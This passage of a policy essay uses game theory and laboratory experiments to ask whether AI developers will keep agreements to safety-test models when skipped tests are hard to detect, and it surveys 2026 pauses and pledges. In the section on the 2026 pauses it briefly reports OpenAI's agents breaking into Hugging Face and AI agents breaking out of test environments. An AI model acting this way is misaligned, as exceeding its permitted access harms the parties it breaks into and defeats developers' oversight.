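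Sufficiently patient developers would therefore test, although nobody sees whether they do. But even if they are all honest, an accident ends their cooperation after 20 releases on average.

In general, if the chance of an accident is f when everyone tests and h when one developer skips, δ must be at least 1/(1 + h − 2f) for the agreement to hold. With these payoffs, the agreement can therefore hold only if skipping a test more than doubles the chance of an accident. If skipping raises the chance only from 5% to 10%, no amount of patience is enough, and changing the length of the punishment doesn't help.

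More developers make this much harder. The figures of 5% and 20% are for two developers, if a tested model has a 2.5% chance of causing an accident and an untested one has an 18% chance. With six developers, the chance of at least one accident is 14.1% if all of them test and 27.7% if one skips. The increase is slightly less than double, so an agreement that could hold between two companies can't hold among six. The developers would do better to adopt a charter that penalizes only the company whose model failed. Green and Porter's firms can't single anyone out, but AI developers usually could, because the public usually learns whose model was involved in an accident.

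A temporary punishment lets cooperation resume, but it may have to last a long time. With a δ of 0.95, the two developers would have to skip tests for at least 15 releases after each accident, which is more than seven years at two releases a year. Overall, they would test a little over half the time.

Investigating accidents would help more than adjusting the punishment. Suppose developers stop testing only if an inquiry concludes that someone skipped a test, and that inquiries are right four times out of five. Honest developers then face a 1% chance of breakdown per release instead of 5%, while a skipped test leads to breakdown 16% of the time. The required δ falls only from 0.91 to 0.88, but honest cooperation lasts for 100 releases on average instead of 20. Such an inquiry needs access to a company's records after an accident, which is a smaller demand than access before every release.

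It is doubtful that AI developers would carry out the punishment. Green and Porter argue that firms would start a price war even when they know nobody cheated, because if low prices had no consequences, each firm would have a reason to overproduce the rest of the time. That explains why the firms would want the rule in advance, but once the price has fallen, all of them would gain by agreeing not to punish it that one time. Developers that can talk to each other can also agree to skip the punishment, and if they expect to do so, the threat of it deters nobody.

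The punishment is also strange for a safety agreement, because all the developers would respond to a serious accident by releasing untested models, just when the public and governments were demanding more tests. Developers would also have to know roughly how often accidents happen with and without testing. Green and Porter assume an industry stable enough for firms to learn this, but a new generation of AI models may make last year's accident rate useless.

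Green and Porter showed that sudden price wars can help hold a cartel together. Economists had usually taken them as a sign that the cartel was falling apart or fighting off a newcomer. Similarly, if AI developers stopped testing after an accident and started again later, this wouldn't prove that any of them had cheated.

### Comparing what each developer has seen

An accident is public, but much of the evidence of a skipped test may be private. Developer A's engineers might notice something odd about developer B's model that nobody else has noticed. Economists call this private monitoring, and it makes punishment harder to coordinate. If A stops testing because of what it saw, B may conclude that A is the one breaking the agreement.

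Talk can help here for reasons unrelated to promises. In *Communication and cooperation in repeated games*, Awaya and Krishna (2019) prove that when players monitor each other privately and can't communicate, their payoffs stay near those of a single round. How near depends on the players' patience and the quality of the monitoring. With poor monitoring, developers in the prisoner's dilemma would be limited to payoffs close to 7. Awaya and Krishna also give conditions under which cheap talk lets players earn almost as much as they would from full cooperation. *Private Monitoring and Communication in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021) presents a version for the prisoner's dilemma, in which players need cheap talk to cooperate over the long term.

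The idea of having players tell each other what they have observed goes back to two 1998 papers, one by Olivier Compte and the other by Michihiro Kandori and Hitoshi Matsushima. In 2016 Awaya and Krishna applied it to Stigler's problem of secret price cuts. Each firm knows only its own prices and sales, and the firms exchange sales figures that nobody can check. While they all charge the agreed price, their sales rise and fall together. A secret price cut weakens this correlation, so the cheating firm no longer knows what figure to report to match its rival's.

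Developers might do something similar with test results. Suppose each new generation of models has a 50% chance of sharing some weakness, and the agreed tests show whether it does. If both developers run the tests, their answers match 95% of the time. A developer that skips the tests has to guess, so its answer matches its rival's half the time. Both announce their answers at the same moment, and if the answers differ, both stop testing for good.

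If neither developer announced its result, A would learn nothing about B, because A's own result is equally likely to be "yes" or "no" whatever B does. Cooperation would then be impossible at any δ. When they announce their results, a skipped test raises the chance of a mismatch from 5% to 50%, and the formula for accidents gives a required δ of only 1/1.4, or about 0.71. The developers also have a reason to be truthful, because one that ran the tests and lied about the result would match its rival only 5% of the time.

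Having developers announce their test results partly answers Aumann's objection that any developer can promise to test, whether or not it means to. Announcing a result takes as little effort as promising to test, but a developer that skipped the tests doesn't know what result to announce.

The scheme works only if different developers' results are closely related, which requires tests of something their models have in common. A test of one company's safeguards may provide no information about another's. The results must also be hard to guess without running the tests. If companies announce the result of only one test out of fifty, a company can run that one and skip the rest, so the developers would have to choose which results to compare after the testing was over. Neither developer can be allowed to see the other's results before reporting its own, because a company that skipped the tests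 could copy them.

The two developers also can't tell which of them caused a mismatch, so an agreement between honest developers still ends after about 20 releases. This would be less of a problem with six developers, because if five agree, the sixth is the obvious suspect.

This scheme only illustrates the theory, and no AI developers are known to operate one like it. Real cartels haven't always relied on unverified reports. According to Stigler, some inspected their members' accounts, but even that gave limited assurance that members were keeping to the agreed prices.

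### Races in which cheats may be found out

Some models of AI development include the chance that unsafe work is discovered. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, use a race designed earlier by The Anh Han and his co-authors. Two developers work through a series of rounds towards a large final prize. In each round they share a market worth 4 in proportion to their speed. Safe development costs 1 and has a speed of 1, while unsafe development costs nothing and can have a speed of, for example, 1.5. With probability d, customers discover that a developer has been unsafe and refuse to buy its product that round. An unsafe developer also risks a disaster that wipes out everything it has gained.

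If the race is long, sales in each round matter more than the prize. A developer whose rival is safe gets 4/2 − 1 = 1 by being safe. By being unsafe, it gets 2.4 if nobody finds out and nothing if somebody does. If d is the chance of being found out, its average payoff from being unsafe is 2.4(1 − d), so d must be at least 58% to deter it. If being unsafe also carries a 30% chance of disaster, d only needs to be about 40%.

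These figures are much higher than most of those in the table above because the model leaves out part of the deterrent. A developer that is always safe or always unsafe doesn't change its behaviour when it catches its rival cheating, so the rival loses only one round's sales.

In a short race, the chance of discovery hardly matters. Customers can refuse to buy an unsafe developer's product, but the developer keeps its place in the race. With a prize of 10,000 and a race of 100 rounds, two safe developers each average about 50 a round from the prize. A lone unsafe developer gets the whole prize in two thirds of the time, which is worth about 150 a round before accounting for the risk of disaster. That far exceeds the 2.4 it could lose in sales.

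The risk of disaster can deter unseen defection. If the chance of disaster is above two thirds, a developer with a safe rival does better to be safe too, and the race is a stag hunt. Between one third and two thirds, it does better to be unsafe, and the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Below one third, two unsafe developers do better than two safe ones. Whether a developer that skips testing alone gets a payoff of 8 or 11 may therefore depend on how dangerous developers think their models are, much as in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

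Cimpeanu and colleagues also simulated large populations in which a few developers compete with many others and most compete with only a few. Unsafe behaviour was much rarer in these populations than in ones where every developer competes with every other. But half a dozen large companies chasing the same customers are closer to all competing with one another.

If getting caught only means losing some sales, it won't deter a developer that expects to win the race soon. A penalty would have to reduce its chance of winning. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) studies such a penalty. Before each race, two developers may commit to being safe, and the commitment takes effect only if both agree. If one then breaks it, the other can slow the violator down. In one version, the penalty cuts the violator's speed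 from 1.5 to 0.5 and lowers the punisher's own speed by 0.3.

In a model by Han and colleagues, developers can refuse to commit to safe development, commit and keep their word, or commit and cheat. Some of those that keep their word also punish cheats. Over time, developers copy whoever does best. When the chance of disaster is low, developers that openly take risks and never commit are the most common. At intermediate levels, those that keep their commitments and punish cheats become the most common. When the danger is high enough, most developers develop safely without any agreement. Han and colleagues see an advantage in punishing only cheats, because punishing all unsafe development would also suppress risks worth taking.

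Some cheats survive when punishing a cheat slows the punisher as much as it slows the cheat. Han and colleagues conclude that developers need an effective way to punish violations, and suggest that damage to a cheat's public reputation might be one.

Han and colleagues' model is good evidence for a charter, but not for one that nobody can police, because it assumes that each developer can see what the other did in the previous round. If only one violation in ten were detected, a penalty that cuts a violator's speed by 1 would cut it by only 0.1 on average. Han and colleagues also propose enforcing compliance through legal contracts, which would bring in a court as an outside enforcer. It isn't obvious how one AI company could slow down another without a court or a government.

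### The argument for checks

Supporters of a verifier have become more prominent among the developers. In September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the pace at which they make their models more capable. He cited AI's growing ability to build its own successors and OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. Companies would use the extra time to make models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had taken enough.

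Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so the evaluators could check its safety practices and report incidents. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with governments helping where the law gets in the way. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, though compliance would be hard to verify. He didn't insist on this order, but he called outside evaluation the key step for making any commitment verifiable.

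The evaluators would examine how companies train their models as well as the finished products. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's claim that they can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it says. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, raising d, the chance of detecting a defection, from 0.1 to nearly 1 would lower the required δ, the weight developers place on future rounds, from 0.91 to about 0.5. An agreement could then survive even if developers thought the next release might well be the last one that mattered.

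He is less absolute than Stigler. He thinks companies can and should start setting voluntary standards while they wait for laws, and that this will go better with embedded evaluators. That doesn't imply it would fail without them.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and called on governments to require it of other companies. If the payoff for being the only developer to skip testing is 8, Anthropic's example might be enough, because rivals that could see it testing would want to test too. If the payoff is 11, they would skip testing while Anthropic tested. Amodei's request that governments compel other companies makes more sense in the second case, as does his warning that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom. By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he was proposing legislation to cover testing, auditing and embedded evaluators.

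Others make verification a condition of slowing down at all. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* argues that technical tools for checking AI development would let the two countries slow down without naive trust, and compares them to the methods that made nuclear agreements possible. Countries have more reason than companies to demand such checks, if only because the employees who carry news between companies rarely move between American and Chinese labs.

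Hidden defection can also disable a scheme that looks well designed. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose that developers evaluate their models for dangerous capabilities and pause when a model fails. But a company that secretly skips the evaluation has no failure to report, so nothing triggers the pause. That company also looks safer than one that tests honestly and finds a problem.

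Developers may need legal permission to check on each other. Felstead (2026) warned in June that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic had suggested. According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), Amodei asked for a narrow exemption so that companies could coordinate on safety standards. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson replied that he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought exemptions while lobbying for regulation, because they might be trying to keep out competitors. Cartel economics gives some reason for his caution, since the reports and inspections that would help companies keep a safety agreement could also help them keep one on prices.

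By contrast, Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, argued, according to Fladgate, that AI companies already have strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace without coordinated intervention. In terms of the payoff tables, he was claiming that a company doesn't benefit from being the only one to skip testing. If he is right, hidden defection is not a great threat, and evaluators would mainly reassure Meta's rivals. But a company with those incentives would also lose little by letting evaluators in, apart from their cost and the risk of leaked secrets.

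## What people and AI agents do when they can talk first

Whether a developer should believe a rival's promise depends partly on how often people keep such promises. Economists have measured this by paying volunteers, usually students, according to the points they earn in a game. They compare players who can send messages with players who can't. In these games, cooperating stands for testing and defecting for skipping the tests.

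### Playing in silence

The best-known experiment on groups that can't talk is in Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil's *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty* (1990). It used a many-player stag hunt, in which the least cooperative member limits what everyone can earn. According to Charness's summary, small groups with fixed members reached the best outcome, but large groups didn't. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, attributes this pattern to strategic uncertainty, or players not knowing what the others will do. A large group can therefore fail even if nobody in it is greedy.

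Pairs can also fail to cooperate. Charness had 84 students in Barcelona play ten rounds without messages, each time with a partner drawn at random from a group of six. In the version with payoffs ten times those in the first payoff table, both partners cooperated in only 17% of pairs.

In another version, a lone cooperator got 50 points instead of 0, which lowered the confidence a player needed in their partner to two thirds. Both partners still cooperated in only 21% of pairs. Across all versions, joint cooperation began at 25–35% and soon fell to about 10%, although a few groups kept it up. Protecting the lone cooperator seems to have helped at most a little.

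### One message or two

Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross (1992), in *Communication in Coordination Games*, let players announce what they intended to do. Each player got 1,000 points if both cooperated, a defector got 800 whatever the other did, and a lone cooperator got nothing. Charness reports that in the last 11 of 22 rounds, both players cooperated 0% of the time without messages, 53% when one of them could send a message, and 90% when both could.

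One message raised cooperation much less than two did. When Charness later ran the same game with a single message, both players cooperated in 72% of pairs. Most of the shortfall came from senders who announced that they would defect and then did. They behaved like the level-1 speakers in Crawford's model, who are more likely to cooperate if they also hear a message.

Talk also helps larger groups. Blume and Ortmann (2007) added costless messages to group games in which some equilibria pay every player more than other equilibria do, and found that the messages improved coordination. Charness cites a 1999 experiment by Weber and colleagues on a many-player stag hunt, in which coordination improved as more of the group spoke at the same time. This fits the earlier argument for a public signing over a series of private assurances.

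### Two tests of Aumann's claim

Cooper's game can't test Aumann's claim, because a defector gets 800 points whatever the partner does and so has nothing to gain by lying.

Clark and colleagues therefore compared two games, using 160 students in Manchester. Half of the students played Cooper's game. The others played a version in which two defectors got 700 each, but a defector whose partner cooperated got 900. In the sessions with messages, both partners completed the sentence "I intend to choose" on a computer before choosing. The instructions made clear that the announcement didn't bind them. Each student played ten rounds, with a different partner every time.

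Hardly any pairs cooperated in either game without messages. With messages, both partners cooperated 70% of the time in Cooper's game but only 18.5% of the time in the game where players could gain by lying. More than 80% of the time, students in both games promised to cooperate. But when both partners promised, both kept their word in 93% of pairs in Cooper's game and only 25% in the other.

The 25% figure makes the students sound more dishonest than they were. After exchanging promises, each student cooperated about half the time, so both students in a pair would cooperate about a quarter of the time. But even a 50% rate is far below the 87.5% confidence that a player needed in this game.

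Talk may even have made these students slightly worse off. The share of pairs in which only one partner cooperated rose from 27% without messages to 47% with them. The rates that Clark and colleagues report imply an average payoff of about 649 points per round without messages and 638 with them. Each student would have got 700 if everyone had defected.

(The games also differ in how much confidence they require, since 80% is enough in Cooper's. That probably isn't the main reason for the gap. Students who had exchanged promises in Cooper's game cooperated 96% of the time, which would have been enough in either game.)

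In two further sessions, Clark and colleagues tried payoffs that should make promises easier to believe. Joint cooperation still paid 1,000 each, but a defector now got 900 if the partner also defected and only 700 if the partner cooperated. Anyone who planned to defect therefore wanted the partner to know it, so that the partner would defect too.

The messages were informative, but students used them to agree on the worse outcome. Only about half of the announcements were promises to cooperate. Partners who both said they would defect did so in 21 of 22 cases, while partners who both promised to cooperate did so in 18 of 25. Clark and colleagues suggest that joint defection earned students too many points for them to risk trying for the extra 100. By the same logic, developers that lose little when everyone skips testing might use honest talk to agree to skip it.

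Charness got a very different result. In his main experiment, one randomly chosen partner in each pair wrote down what they intended to do, and the other read it before choosing. With the payoffs in the first table, 89 of 90 senders promised to cooperate. Both partners cooperated in 86% of pairs, compared with 17% when nobody could send a message.

The receivers were right to trust these promises, but only by a small margin. Senders kept 79 of 89 promises, or about 89%, and trusting them was worthwhile if they kept at least 87.5%. If senders had broken two more, defecting would have been the better reply. Across all three versions of the game, senders kept 94% of their promises to cooperate.

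### Why the results differ

The table below compares the experiments, with the payoffs scaled down to match the earlier tables. The four numbers are what a player gets when both cooperate, when the player defects and the other cooperates, when both defect, and when the player cooperates and the other defects.

| Experiment | Payoffs | Who sends messages | Both cooperate, no messages | Both cooperate, with messages |
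|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues | 10, 8, 8, 0 | One partner | 0% | 53% |
| Cooper and colleagues | 10, 8, 8, 0 | Both | 0% | 90% |
| Clark and colleagues | 10, 8, 8, 0 | Both | 2% | 70% |
| Charness | 10, 8, 8, 0 | One partner | not run | 72% |
| Clark and colleagues | 10, 9, 7, 0 | Both | 5.5% | 18.5% |
| Charness | 10, 9, 7, 0 | One partner | not run | 84% |
| Charness | 9, 8, 7, 0 | One partner | 17% | 86% |
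| Charness | 9, 12, 7, 1 | One partner | not run | 2% |

Payoffs can't explain why the Barcelona and Manchester results differ so much, because Charness ran the Manchester game himself with 24 students. Every sender promised to cooperate, and both partners cooperated in 84% of pairs.

He considers several other explanations. When both partners send messages at once, each has more to work out, which might make promises less credible. But Cooper's players did better with two messages than with one, at least in a game where nobody gained by lying. Charness's students wrote on paper, and a promise on paper may feel more binding than one typed into a computer.

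To test whether writing alone made people honest, Charness had 18 students play a prisoner's dilemma, the game in the last row of the table. Senders promised to cooperate in 71 of 90 pairs but kept that promise in only seven. Putting a promise in writing didn't stop people from lying when they had an incentive to. Writing might still have mattered in the stag hunt, where the promise is self-committing.

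The remaining possibility is that students in the two cities expected different things of each other, but Charness draws no firm conclusion. Messages increased cooperation in both cities, but nobody could have predicted from the payoffs alone whether they would lead to joint cooperation in a fifth of pairs or in most of them.

### When the sender has already chosen

In the experiments described so far, senders wrote their messages before they chose what to do. Farrell had suggested that the order matters, and that Aumann's objection is compelling if the sender chooses before speaking. Charness tested the idea with another 36 students, in the version of his game where a lone cooperator gets 10 points.

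Senders recorded their choice before writing the message, and receivers knew this. Most senders (82%) still promised to cooperate, but only 57% of those promises were true. Both partners cooperated in 38% of pairs, compared with 88% when senders wrote the message before choosing and 13% when there were no messages. Of the six groups, two cooperated almost all the time, two soon stopped almost entirely, and two were still mixed after ten rounds. With so few groups, the difference from play without messages is not statistically significant on Charness's most cautious test.

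In theory, it shouldn't matter whether the sender chooses before or after sending the message, since a sender could plan both steps in advance. Charness suggests that receivers more readily notice the sender's reason to lie when the sender has already chosen. The order may also matter because expecting to be believed can't change a choice the sender has already made.

If a developer sets a launch date before it signs a pledge to test, its pledge resembles those of the senders who had already chosen. Rivals have more reason to believe a pledge that the developer signs before it plans the release. They would also want to know whether the people who sign the pledge decide when to launch.

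### Words and past conduct

Developers can also judge each other by their past actions. Duffy and Feltovich (2000), in *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, compared stated intentions with information about past actions in 13 sessions of 20 students each. In some sessions, one player in each pair could announce an intended choice. In others, one player could see what the other had done with a different partner in the previous round. The remaining sessions had neither.

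In the stag hunt, joint cooperation paid 70 each, defecting paid 55 whatever the partner did, and cooperating alone paid 10. Students cooperated 61% of the time with no information, 76% when one partner could see the other's last choice, and 84% when one could send a message. In the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators got 70 each, two defectors got 40 each, and a lone defector got 80 while the partner got 10. Cooperation rose from 22% with no information to 40% when one partner could either see the other's last choice or send a message.

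Duffy and Feltovich had expected past conduct to work better than words in the prisoner's dilemma, because a promise to cooperate has so little credibility in that game. Over all rounds, it made almost no difference whether students had their partner's words or past conduct to go on. Part of the reason may be that these students gained only 10 points by defecting against a cooperator. Charness's students gained 30, and cooperated only 10% of the time. If so, a developer's promise may be worth something even in a prisoner's dilemma, as long as a head start isn't very valuable.

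More information doesn't always increase cooperation. Duffy and Feltovich cite a 1997 experiment by Wilson and Sell in which people repeatedly contributed to a common fund. Players contributed less when they could only talk, or only see each other's past contributions, than when they could do neither. When they could do both, they contributed about as much as when they could do neither.

Duffy and Feltovich's students always saw accurate information. In *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019) also tested unreliable information. Their players sustained some cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma whether they saw each other's choices exactly, shared the same noisy signal of those choices, or each received a private one. With noisy signals, players used more lenient strategies, which limited the damage from false alarms.

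Dvorak and Fehrler let players talk in a similar game in *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty*. Talking before the game was enough to keep cooperation high when players could see each other's choices, but they needed to keep talking during the game when they saw only noisy signals. This suggests that developers that can't observe each other's testing need regular contact after they sign an agreement. But even a noisy signal gives some information, so these experiments don't show that cooperation would survive if a skipped test left no trace.

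### Language models as players

Researchers have started running similar experiments on AI agents, which are language models that receive the rules as text and reply with a choice. The results are evidence about those agents, not about the companies that build them, where people decide what to release.

Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, had four models play a stag hunt. Each got 10 points if all four hunted the stag. Otherwise, those that hunted the stag got nothing and those that hunted a hare got 3. In some games, each model could broadcast one word before choosing. With four different models (Mixtral, Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek), cooperation rose from 0% without the word to 96.7% with it. With two pairs of models, each pair from the same family, cooperation rose from 52.2% to 100%.

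This is a much easier game than the one in the first payoff table. To hunt the stag, a player needs to be only 30% confident that all three others will too, or about 67% confident in each. A hare hunter gets 3 whatever the others do, so Aumann's objection doesn't apply. The instructions also told the models to send a message that would help them coordinate. Madmoun and Lahlou don't say how many games the 96.7% is based on.

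They found a less encouraging result in a game where four models could contribute tokens to a common fund and then pay to punish each other. Each token returned only 0.4 to the model that contributed it. Talk raised contributions from 48% to 71% but lowered the average payoff from 184 to 128, because models that had signalled cooperation were exploited and punished by the others. When each token returned its full value to the contributor, talk raised contributions to 100% and raised payoffs too, but there was no longer a dilemma because contributing cost nothing.

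In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) replaced one model in the stag hunt with a simple program that always broadcast "stag" but hunted a hare. Each condition had 20 games of five rounds. Even without the program, all four models hunted the stag in only 77% of rounds, so the earlier result may not be as close to perfect as it looks.

The liar made joint cooperation impossible by design, so the experiment measures how the other three models responded. They hunted the stag 98% of the time in the first round. After seeing the liar's choice, they did so 43% of the time in the second round and 38% in the fifth. Mixtral and DeepSeek usually switched to hares for good, while Qwen and Llama usually kept trying for a stag they could not catch. The models that tended to switch averaged 2.42 points a round, compared with 0.45 for those that tended to persist.

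El Mir and colleagues also restricted which messages each model could see. When each model saw only its two neighbours' messages and knew about the restriction, all four hunted the stag in 5% of rounds, compared with every round when they had the same restriction but didn't know about it. El Mir and colleagues conclude that thinking about hidden messages harmed cooperation more than missing them did. That may be right, but the researchers also told the informed models to consider what unseen players might have said and whether it was safe to cooperate, which could easily have prompted the models' doubts.

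In *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, Lore and Heydari (2026) had pairs of small models play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. One-sentence messages usually made the rate of cooperation steadier from round to round. But the paper's measure of steadiness doesn't show whether cooperation became more common, because models that always defected would count as perfectly steady.

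None of these experiments tests hidden defection. In both stag hunts, the models could see what the others had done in earlier rounds, which is how they caught the liar.

### From students to companies

The students played for small sums, earning an average of about $10 each in Charness's experiment and about £8 in Manchester. Multiplying every payoff by a billion wouldn't change the break-even threshold of 87.5%, but a company that could lose its place in the market might want a much better chance than that.

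Developers also get far less practice than the students did. Each Manchester session took less than an hour, while ten rounds would take a developer five years at two releases a year. The students learned after every round whether their partner had kept a promise, and those in Barcelona went on trusting each other through ten rounds. Developers might never find out which promises their rivals had kept.

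Other differences favour the companies. Most of these experiments kept partners anonymous and changed them every round so that nobody could build a reputation. Charness thinks reputation may make coordination easier outside the laboratory. He also suggests that talking face to face may work better than sending a note, and cites a 1977 experiment by Dawes and colleagues in which personal conversation increased contributions even in a dilemma. Executives who know each other can have such conversations if their lawyers allow it.

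Lawyers may also change what the companies say. "I intend to play B" is unambiguous when there are only two choices. A company's lawyers might prefer a vaguer promise, which would tell rivals less. But if a company could be sued for breaking a specific promise, the promise would no longer be cheap talk, and rivals would have more reason to believe it.

Finally, most of the experiments on promises involved pairs. Suppose each of six developers kept its promise 94% of the time, as Charness's senders did, independently of the others. The chance that any one developer's five rivals would all test is then about 73%. If shared testing fails when even one rival skips, that developer should skip too, because it needs an 87.5% chance of success. If shared testing can survive one rival skipping, the chance of success rises to about 97%, and the developer should test.

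## Which game developers are in, and how their pledges have held

In the experiments, researchers chose the payoffs and told them to the players. Nobody has measured AI developers' payoffs, and the developers themselves may not know them. The best available evidence on whether a developer gets a payoff of 8 or 11 from being the only one to skip tests is what the companies do, what they have promised, and how well they have kept those promises.

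### Three accounts of the payoffs

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), an early formal model of the race, is close to a prisoner's dilemma. In it, teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses an amount of safety work, s, between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster and every team gets 0. A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − e if a rival does, where e (for enmity) is how much the team minds losing.

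Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's skill, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader does s of safety work, its rival can accept defeat and expect (1 − e)s. Or it can overtake the leader by doing slightly less than s − Δ, and expect about that much. The rival accepts defeat if

(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ,

which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader therefore does Δ/e of safety work, or all of it if its lead is at least e.

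With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader does 40% of the safety work, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the chance of disaster rises to 80%. Two equally skilled teams do no safety work, although both would be far better off if both did all of it.

A leader in this model cuts corners only because its rival would otherwise overtake it. The favourite in Berentsen's model of doping behaves similarly, doping only to offset the underdog's doping. Armstrong and colleagues also found that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities. If that is right, developers that want to reassure each other should share evidence that they have tested their models, but be more careful about revealing how capable the models are.

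In the stag hunt account, developers gain more when they all test than they would from a head start, and they skip tests only because they expect others to skip them.

Zuckerberg's view is that companies already have strong incentives to move safely without coordinating. For that to hold, a company must, unlike in a stag hunt, be better off testing even when a rival skips it. The payoffs might look like this.

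| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 9, 9 | 7.5, 8 |
| A skips | 8, 7.5 | 7, 7 |

If only one developer tests, it now gets 7.5 instead of 0, perhaps because cautious customers stay with it or it avoids lawsuits. Testing is better for A whatever B does. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg pointed to a delay at Meta, which is the sort of behaviour these payoffs would produce.

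The three accounts make different predictions about a single release.

| Payoffs | If rivals are sure to test | If rivals are sure to skip |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Skips | Skips |
| Stag hunt | Tests | Skips |
| Testing pays alone | Tests | Tests |

Developers are rarely certain whether their rivals will test, which makes it hard to tell which game they are in. We would need to watch a developer that was certain its rivals would test to tell a prisoner's dilemma from a stag hunt, and one that was certain its rivals would skip testing to tell a stag hunt from Zuckerberg's case.

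### The pauses of 2026

Until February 2026, Anthropic pledged to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, regardless of what its rivals did. It withdrew that pledge that month, and according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor.

This is nearly what Armstrong's model predicts, since the leader there does safety work in proportion to its lead. But a company in a stag hunt would also behave this way if it doubted its rivals, because pausing alone is its worst outcome. The change is harder to reconcile with the view that caution is in a company's interest whatever its rivals do. Anthropic, at least, didn't seem to believe in February that it could count on that.

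Several developers then paused or delayed their work. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*), and paused training of its latest models again in September. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the UN Security Council on 23 September that the company would slow down (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Days later, news came that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic announced at the end of August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, and in November it put off training its next model.

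What we can infer about a company's payoffs from a delay depends on what the company expected its rivals to do. These delays therefore may not support Zuckerberg, even though companies accepted them without any binding agreement.

Suppose A held back a model when it thought there was a 50% chance that B would do the same. A's expected payoff from holding back was 4.5 + L/2, where L is the payoff to a developer that tests alone. Skipping the test had an expected payoff of 7.5 in the stag hunt and 9 in the prisoner's dilemma, so L must have been at least 6 in the first game or 9 in the second. Both figures are far above the 0 in the original tables, and either would mean that a lone tester is fairly safe.

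Suppose A was 90% sure that B would hold back. In the stag hunt, A would then hold back even if L was 0. The same delay could therefore come from a company with little to fear from being the only one to test, or from one with a lot to fear that trusted its rival. Since OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training that summer, and were under pressure to do so, trust is at least a possible explanation.

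Companies in a prisoner's dilemma can also accept delays when they expect to meet again or think someone is watching. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, journalists, customers and governments paid much closer attention to the leading developers. A company that would normally cut corners might have thought it was a bad time to be caught. If so, we can infer little from its behaviour in September about what it will do once attention moves elsewhere.

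The companies' pauses may also have been ordinary prudence. An AI agent that breaks out of its test environment is a problem for the company training it, whether or not the company ever sells the model. Pausing to fix that problem doesn't show that the company would hold back a model that seemed to work well until it had finished the agreed tests.

GPT-6.1 Astra is more relevant because OpenAI held back a release, which suggests that the company's internal tests can stop a launch. But OpenAI was already selling GPT-6 Astra, so it lost less by waiting than a company with nothing comparable on the market would have.

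Payoffs also need not be the same for every developer, or stay the same for a whole year. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, rising danger turns flat-out racing into mutual restraint. Something similar might explain Anthropic's change of direction between February and November. If the break-ins persuaded its leaders that the models were more dangerous than they had thought, the company could have moved from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt, or from a stag hunt to a position where waiting is its best choice whatever the others do. Public pressure would explain the change about as well.

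A more informative case would be a company that, with no recent scandal, held back a profitable model for months after a rival had released a better one. That would be hard to explain with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. A company rushing out an untested model because its rivals had paused would be good evidence for a prisoner's dilemma. The events of 2026 are consistent with all three accounts, though anyone who accepts Zuckerberg's has to explain why Anthropic thought its original pledge was too burdensome to keep.

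### What developers have promised

Developers have been signing pledges about safety since at least 2023. The table lists the main ones that involve several companies, including a body that three of them were planning in September 2026. (CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing centre in the US Department of Commerce.)

| Pledge | Promise on testing | Who checks | Cost of a breach |
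|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Test models internally and externally before release | Nobody | None stated |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Measure risks, and don't release a model if they are too high | Each company | None stated |
| Agreements with CAISI, 2026 | Let government testers examine models | CAISI | None announced |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Monitor models and have outsiders assess the controls | An auditor and a committee of the company's board | None stated |
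| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Follow common standards for testing before release | Probably certified outside auditors | Undecided |
| Paris call, November 2026 | Support independent evaluation "where appropriate" | Independent evaluators and national authorities | None stated |

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the 2023 commitments. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16*, the commitments were non-binding and covered only future models more capable than anything then available. This limit makes some sense, since there is less reason to test a model that is weaker than its predecessors, but it also lets a company avoid the commitments by deciding that its new model isn't capable enough to count.

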